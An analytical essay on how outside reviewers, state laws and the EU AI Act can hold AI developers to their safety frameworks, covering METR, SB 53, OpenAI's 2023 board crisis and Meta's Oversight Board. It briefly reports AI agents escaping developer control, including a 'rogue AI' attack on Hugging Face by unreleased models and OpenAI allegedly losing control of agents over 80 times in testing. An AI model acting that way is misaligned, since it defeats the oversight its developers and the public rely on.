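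METR published both documents on 5 November. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned public share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

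Anthropic thus accepted that it had met the threshold, but not METR's suggestion that its July models might already have done so. METR's work probably had some influence, given the timing, but Anthropic had other reasons to be careful. American securities law lets investors sue over misleading statements in a filing of this kind, which is a stronger threat than any METR could make. METR could not have ordered Anthropic to declare the threshold met or decided what should happen next. Under the 2023 policy, crossing a threshold without adequate safety measures would have meant a pause, but since February 2026 a pause has no longer been automatic.

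A developer that invites reviewers exposes itself to criticism that more secretive competitors avoid. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing a lot of information, some of it alarming. METR could dispute Anthropic's figure only because Anthropic had shown it the private version. If the public punishes the companies that disclose most, others will disclose less.

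### California's SB 53

A government can make review compulsory. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first American law regulating developers of the most advanced models. Developers that train such models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state, and must not make materially misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can sue for violations, each of which carries a penalty of at most $1 million.

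SB 53 prohibits a developer from breaking its framework but allows it to weaken the framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises to test every new model for a month breaks the law if it releases one after a week. If it first shortens the promised test to a week and publishes its explanation in time, the same release complies with its framework. The law does not let the attorney general reject the company's reasons.

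A framework's wording can also make a breach hard to establish. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only for models that both posed a high cybersecurity risk and could work alone for long periods, and told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court under SB 53, and the attorney general does not appear to have done so. OpenAI, which wrote the framework, therefore benefited from an ambiguity it could have avoided.

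SB 53 also proved narrower than its supporters wanted. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The law's duty to report a loss of control over a model, for example, applies only if someone is killed or injured. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

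### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act also makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. The state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated that ban out of the final law.

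The European Union's AI Act comes closer to letting a reviewer stop a release. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of what their own safety frameworks promise. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

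Many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, send it to the AI Office and explain any changes. They must generally give the office an unredacted copy, which METR could not give its readers in November. The Commission can ask whether a revised framework still satisfies the Act, so a company that weakens its framework too much cannot defend itself by showing that it followed the new version.

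It is unknown how firmly the Commission will use these powers. By early December it had held them for only four months, and it does not appear to have used them to fine a developer or withdraw a model. Withdrawal would apply only in Europe, so a company could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

### California's suit against OpenAI

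The most serious state action so far relies mainly on older law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. At the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI for information, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania attorney general's office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

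California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. Neither law depends on SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The public nuisance law lets officials ask a court to end a condition that endangers the community, and they have traditionally used it against things like pollution.

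Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. He also says that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the attack was foreseeable. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If he wins on the deception claim, a developer's public assurances about safety could expose it to liability even where SB 53 does not apply. That would encourage companies to keep their promises, but also to make fewer and vaguer ones.

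Bonta's office also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, an attorney general with legal power to demand documents learned less in some respects than METR did through access Anthropic gave it voluntarily. The state can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, and developers release new models every few months.

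The suit seeks civil penalties and an injunction, a court order requiring OpenAI to do or stop doing something. OpenAI could appeal an injunction, but it could not declare it void and tell the police to ignore it, as a national government might. A judge can fine a company that disobeys, and the state will collect the fine.

### Whether anyone can void a weakened commitment

None of these reviewers has an express power to void a change to a safety framework and restore the old text, as Israel's Supreme Court did with the reasonableness standard. OpenAI's board and the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects could reverse a change, but they would be acting as the company's own management, which could change its mind again the next month. The European Commission can find that a new framework is too weak to satisfy the AI Act, but it would be judging the framework against the Act, not against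 the developer's earlier promise, which could have been stricter. California can penalise a company for breaking or misrepresenting its framework. A court there might order a company to resume a precaution it had dropped, but only if some other law required that precaution.

| Reviewer | Source of authority | What a negative finding triggers | Who can remove the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board, and agreements with two states | It can require safety measures or halt a release | The Foundation's board can replace members; abolishing the committee would break the agreement with California |
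| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's founding documents | Trustees can advise the board or elect different directors | A large majority of shareholders can change its rules |
| METR | The developer's invitation | It publishes its conclusions, subject to redaction; the developer decides how to respond | The developer can end its access but cannot abolish it |
| California's attorney general | SB 53 and older state laws | A lawsuit for penalties, or an injunction under the older laws | Voters; legislators can also narrow the laws |
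| New York's attorney general and new AI office | The RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A lawsuit for penalties of up to $3 million | Voters elect the attorney general; legislators can abolish the office |
| The European Commission's AI Office | The EU's AI Act | Fines, orders to reduce risk, or withdrawal of a model from the EU market | The Commission can reorganise the office; EU legislators can change its powers |

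## What an AI safety reviewer could rely on in place of a state

A reviewer of an AI developer has no electorate or civil service behind it, but other people and institutions could provide some of the same support. Unlike a constitutional court, the reviewer also has a government above the body it reviews, so it can ask an ordinary judge to enforce any legal right it has.

### Publishing without the company's consent

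A court publishes its reasons whether or not the government likes them. An AI reviewer could get a similar power by signing a contract before the review starts that lets it publish its findings without the company's approval. Few reviewers seem to have such a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes rigorous outside audits of AI developers, finds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks for third-party replication. The developer had promised to share materials and ask experts for input, but not to let anyone reproduce or audit its results.

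Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. Meta has less control over the decisions of its Oversight Board, which reviews what the company removes from or leaves on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) give Meta about three days to check a decision for personal information about people who have not agreed to its release, and Meta cannot change the substance. An AI safety reviewer could similarly list the few kinds of information a company may remove, such as security details, and send disputes to an arbitrator.

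Publishing would be harder for an AI reviewer than for the Oversight Board, because much of the reviewer's evidence would interest the developer's competitors. The Board also relies on Meta for information, and Meta can decline requests it considers unnecessary or legally risky. A right to publish would be of little use to an AI reviewer if the developer could choose what the reviewer saw.

Businesses that read a reviewer's published findings also have a harder time punishing an AI developer than voters have punishing a government. Voters only have to vote against the government at the next election, while a business that drops an AI model has to find another that is as good and rebuild its software around it. So C in the earlier formula, the loss if people notice, is probably small for a developer with no close rival. Publication matters more when the readers have some power of their own,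 as regulators and large investors do.

### How OpenAI's board lost to its own staff

A developer depends most on its staff, and in November 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive, Sam Altman, against the board that had dismissed him. The directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had the legal power to remove Altman by a vote. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, wrote a report at the request of other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) coverage of Sutskever's testimony in Elon Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

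OpenAI's directors had found it hard to check what Altman told them. In the winter of 2022, he said that a safety committee the company shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

On Friday 17 November, the board voted four to none to dismiss Altman. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he decided to leave with Altman. Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held a licence to its technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could not get a clear explanation from the directors. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that by Saturday Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company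 to employ OpenAI's staff. Microsoft then offered a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to leave.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signers included Sutskever and Mira Murati, who had briefly been interim chief executive (Zahn, *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, 2023).

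The board reinstated Altman within five days of dismissing him. Sutskever testified that he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors because it made the threats to leave more credible. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats. Nadella acknowledged vetoing some candidates for the new board and approving others. He said he had proposed mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

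The dismissal took legal effect as soon as the directors voted, but OpenAI was worth little without people to run it. Employees could see from the letter what the others intended to do, much as officials can learn from a published ruling what other officials will do. Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk of signing, since the staff could have moved there together and carried on roughly the same work. Civil servants who side against a court usually cannot do that with another government.

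The episode is a poor test of whether staff would defend a safety ruling. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion but had not expected to destabilise the company. It also found that they had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that concerns about product safety had not prompted their decision. Sutskever did complain in his report that the environment Altman had created was unsuited to developing safe AI, so safety was probably one of the directors' concerns. But the directors gave staff no specific finding, such as a failed test, to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. Employees might react differently to a reviewer that stopped one model for a stated reason and left their chief executive in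 place.

Employees who agree with a reviewer may still have reasons to keep quiet. Fortune (2024) describes an unusual OpenAI agreement under which staff who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox exposed the agreement in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce it.

### Cloud providers, insurers, auditors and customers

Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI gave Microsoft the right to take part in major decisions affecting its commercial use of the technology, and to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI. Both rights would be very useful to a safety reviewer.

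A cloud provider could in principle use such rights to refuse computing power for a training run that a reviewer had forbidden. Microsoft instead used its position to help restore OpenAI's management, which was in its shareholders' interest. By 2026 Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, according to Luciano-Adams, and a supplier with that large a stake in a customer is unlikely to cut the customer off. Google and Meta own many of the data centres they use, so an outside provider would have even less power over them.

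Insurers have a better motive, since they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer could make cover conditional on the reviewer's approval, just as building insurers often require sprinklers. But a large developer can choose to go without insurance, and the worst accidents could cost more than any insurer could pay.

Financial auditors are private reviewers whose signatures matter to regulators and lenders. A listed company must publish audited accounts, and lenders often ask for them too, so an auditor can cause the company trouble by refusing to sign, without having to punish anyone. Large customers could similarly demand a safety auditor's signed opinion before buying access to a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that such auditors get secure access to non-public information and keep checking a developer's systems over time. If the developer chose and paid them, they would have the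 same conflict of interest as financial auditors.

No leading developer appears to have lost its computing supply, its insurance or a major contract because a safety reviewer objected. The case for relying on outside parties rests mostly on what they could do. The one large partner that intervened in such a dispute helped the chief executive.

### A release that needs a signature

A developer can ignore a critical report by doing nothing. But if the developer needs the reviewer's signature to release a model, doing nothing leaves the model unreleased, so the developer has to persuade the reviewer. Requiring a signature is the closest an AI reviewer can come to issuing a self-executing ruling.

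OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, but a release goes ahead if the committee is slow, badly informed or short of members. If a release required the reviewer's signature, those failings would delay it instead. The requirement would also make it less attractive for a developer to retaliate by leaving the reviewer's seats empty, because the vacancies would block its own products. Israel's justice minister could leave Supreme Court seats empty because the remaining judges kept hearing cases. The developer might argue that a reviewer without a quorum no longer counts, as the Israeli cabinet argued about the television council, so the rules should state in advance that an empty seat does not amount to consent.

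The rules for review also need to deal with delay. If a developer can treat 30 days of silence as approval, it can send the important documents on day 29. The 30 days should start only when the reviewer has what it asked for, though a reviewer could abuse that rule by repeatedly asking for more documents.

A developer can make the reviewer's signature a legal requirement by stating in its founding documents that managers have no authority to release a model without it. It can also add a technical barrier by giving the reviewer one of two digital keys needed to put the model on public servers. The developer's engineers would have built this barrier and could probably get around it, but they would have to do so deliberately, and each of them could refuse.

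Signatures suit releases better than training or internal use, because a release happens on a particular day, while a company may train a model and use it internally for months beforehand. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that had not yet been released. A reviewer could sign off on each stage of a large training run, but it might stop reading carefully if it had to sign something every week.

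### What Meta's Oversight Board shows about retaliation

A company has a reason to get rid of a reviewer that can block a valuable product. The usual protections against this are money held in trust, fixed terms and appointment by outsiders. Meta's Oversight Board is the closest private test of these protections.

Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), members serve three-year terms and can serve at most three. A committee of the Board selects candidates and independent trustees appoint them, although Meta appoints the trustees. The trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for a decision about content. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the Board. Meta pays into a trust and cannot take the money back.

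When the Board rules on a particular post, Meta must carry out the ruling within seven days unless doing so could break the law. The Board had issued more than 200 of these binding rulings by May 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). The Board's co-chairs write that Meta has kept its promise to uphold them (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*). They have an interest in saying so, but defiance would be easy to spot because anyone could see whether Meta had restored or removed the post.

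The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies. Meta must answer each recommendation within 60 days but can refuse it. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives these results as of August 2025:

| What happened to the recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
| Meta carried it out fully, with published evidence | 60 |
| Meta carried it out partly, with published evidence | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
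| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published evidence | 47 |
| Meta declined it, in some cases after studying whether it was feasible | 46 |
| Meta left it out or reframed it | 26 |

The Board reports that Meta has implemented, is working on or already does 74% of the 317 recommendations it counts. Published evidence shows full implementation of only 19%, or 34% including partial implementation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts the share at 80% of 326 recommendations, but includes those that Meta has only promised to explore.

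Meta follows the Board's binding decisions more reliably than its advice, probably in part because the decisions are easier to carry out, as sceptics about courts would expect. Restoring one post takes much less work than changing a policy for billions of users. Some of the advice also had an effect. Meta started labelling AI-made images and video after the Board recommended it, and stopped automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", about people it considered dangerous.

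The Board's powers were least useful when Meta rewrote its rules. On 7 January 2025, Meta said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Nothing in the charter required Meta to ask the Board first. In April the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not said publicly whether it had studied their effects on human rights (Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*). The Board could only recommend that Meta now study those effects. Later that year Meta asked for the Board's advice on extending Community Notes, in which users add context to posts, beyond the United States.

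A developer's safety reviewer could easily end up in the same position, with power over individual releases but not over the framework it applies to them. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the Board itself became more permissive about harmful speech after Meta's change. That would fit the sceptical account of cautious judges, although the argument rests on only a few decisions.

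Meta could put pressure on the Oversight Board without dismissing anyone, because it decides the Board's future funding. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in 2026 that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. In May, the company added money to keep the Board running through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, citing Reuters, gives the amount as $13 million. The Board reported receiving $30 million in 2024.

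The Board would like to advise AI companies too, which could make it less dependent on Meta. Tolomia reports that this would require changes to the Board's governing documents and that Meta has not moved forward with them. A developer setting up a similar body should let it take other clients from the start.

The company should also pay the reviewer once, in advance. An endowment of $750 million that earned 4% a year after inflation could cover spending of $30 million a year indefinitely. That is less than 0.1% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in the spring of 2026. But an endowment cannot make a company hand over information, and Meta's reduced referrals suggest that a resentful company would withhold that next.

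### Contracts, false statements and whistleblowers

The customer whose builder refused to repay her could call on the state because she had a legal claim. A reviewer can get a similar claim if the developer promises in a contract to follow its decisions. A company can normally rewrite its own policy alone, but it needs the other party's consent to change a contract. That party needs a reason to refuse, though, and a reviewer hoping for another grant might agree to weaken its own rights.

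The contract would have to be precise enough for a judge to apply. If a company promises to pause when its safety measures "fall behind", the parties could disagree about what that means. The contract could instead let the reviewer decide whether the company has reached that point. Courts generally respect such clauses unless the decision is dishonest or plainly wrong. They may be less willing to order a company to stop its main business, and may award damages instead. The reviewer would struggle to prove a financial loss, so the contract should set an amount in advance.

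Even without a contract, the reviewer gets some help from liability for false statements, which California is testing in its suit against OpenAI. A developer could be liable if it announced that it released nothing without the reviewer's signature and then released something unsigned, but not if it openly dropped the requirement first.

Whistleblower law could help a reviewer learn what a developer has not told it. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It does not protect someone who sends documents to a private reviewer. A developer could partly fill this gap by giving all its employees written permission to speak to the reviewer.

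### One deleted promise under three designs

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to pause training if a model shows dangerous skills before safeguards are ready. A model then shows those skills. A three-month pause would cost $500 million, so the company's managers delete the promise and keep training, and the reviewer declares the deletion void.

If the reviewer is only an adviser, the company doesn't have to act on its report. The managers read it, and the training run continues while the two sides argue about redactions. If the reviewer can publish without the company's consent, customers and regulators may ask questions, but SB 53 still lets the company make the change as long as it publicly explains why. The reviewer's declaration is only an opinion, and the managers will restore the promise only if they expect criticism to harm them more than a pause would.

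In the second design, the company's founding documents require the reviewer's signature for any change that weakens the framework. Without that signature, the deletion has no legal effect and the promise remains in force. But the computers keep running until the directors tell the managers to pause and an engineer stops the run. If the managers refuse, the directors can dismiss them, at the risk of a revolt like the one at OpenAI. If the directors also refuse, the reviewer has to go to court, which it can do only if the documents give it the right to sue. Requiring a signature for each new stage of training would make the breach easier to prove.

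The developer could still escape its promise in several ways. Its shareholders might be able to change the founding documents, as a large enough majority can change the rules of Anthropic's trust. Its managers could leave the promise in place but deny that the model had shown dangerous skills, much as OpenAI relied on the wording of its framework to defend the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. They could also move the run to a subsidiary that the documents do not cover.

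The third design keeps the signature and adds contracts with outside parties. The developer deposits $600 million with a bank, which must pay it to a charity if the reviewer certifies that the developer has broken its promise. The same certificate requires the cloud provider to suspend the training run and allows large customers to cancel their contracts without a fee. The reviewer is a party to the contracts with the bank and the cloud provider, so the developer cannot change them without the reviewer's knowledge.

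The bank is the most dependable of these parties, because it has no interest in the model and could face a lawsuit if it refused to pay. The provider would lose income by suspending the run, so it might look for reasons to wait. Customers who liked the model could stay.

Some invented figures show how much each design might add. Suppose there is a 30% chance that bad publicity costs the developer $400 million in business, a 50% chance that breaking the signature rule leads to legal trouble that costs another $400 million, and an 80% chance that the bank pays out the deposit.

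| Design | Expected loss from continuing to train | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory report | 0.3 × $400 million = $120 million | Continues |
| Required signature | $120 million + 0.5 × $400 million = $320 million | Continues |
| Required signature and outside contracts | $320 million + 0.8 × $600 million = $800 million | Pauses |

The deposit changes the decision once it exceeds $225 million, which is the remaining $180 million divided by 0.8. If a pause would cost $2 billion, the deposit would have to exceed $2.1 billion. A deposit set when the company was small would become too small to change the decision as the company's models became more valuable, unless the contract tied the deposit to spending on training.

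The developer could still get around this design by training in its own data centres, waiting for the contracts to expire, or asking a judge to block the payment. American courts can refuse to enforce a fixed sum that looks like a punishment rather than an estimate of loss. The reviewer has to know that training is continuing before it can certify anything, so the cloud provider may be more useful as a source of records than as an enforcer.

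The reviewer might also be wrong, and one mistaken certificate could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars and help a less careful competitor overtake it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its own promise to pause. A quick appeal to independent arbitrators would reduce this risk, but training would have to stay paused during the appeal. Otherwise, the developer could keep training by appealing every certificate.

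### Whether a private reviewer can outlast the company's goodwill

No law requires a developer to accept any of these designs, and a developer that accepts them may later want to withdraw. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher, raised this objection about Facebook's Oversight Board, saying its "only leverage is that which Facebook chooses to give it" (TheWrap's *Is Facebook’s 2-Year-Old Oversight Board Really Holding the Tech Giant Accountable?*). A company determined not to pause can refuse to sign, or sign and let the arrangement lapse. There is also little need for a reviewer if the company would pause anyway.

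The Board's history gives this objection some support, though less than Linvill's remark suggests. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, criticises the project but credits it with meaningful independence from Meta and real reforms. Meta added to the Board's funding about a year after the Board sharply criticised the January 2025 changes. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reports that the Board was still criticising the company in October 2026, this time for removing posts about the anti-Trump "No Kings" protests and the Brazilian election. But Meta was contributing less money and had raised the possibility of ending its funding altogether.

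The best reply is that a company that wants a reviewer now may be unable to remove it later. OpenAI's safety committee is an example, because the company is still bound by what it promised California to get its restructuring through. Developers also need things from investors, large customers and governments, any of whom could ask for a reviewer as a condition. Courts can be disabled too, as the takeover of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal showed, but they tend to last longer than company reviewers because a government usually needs more people's cooperation to disable one.

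This reply works only if the developer needs someone else's agreement before it can take away the reviewer's powers, money or access. Meta accepted that condition for changes to the Board's charter but kept control of future funding. The Board's current funding runs only through 2028, and a reviewer that knows when its money may run out has a reason to become more lenient as the date approaches.
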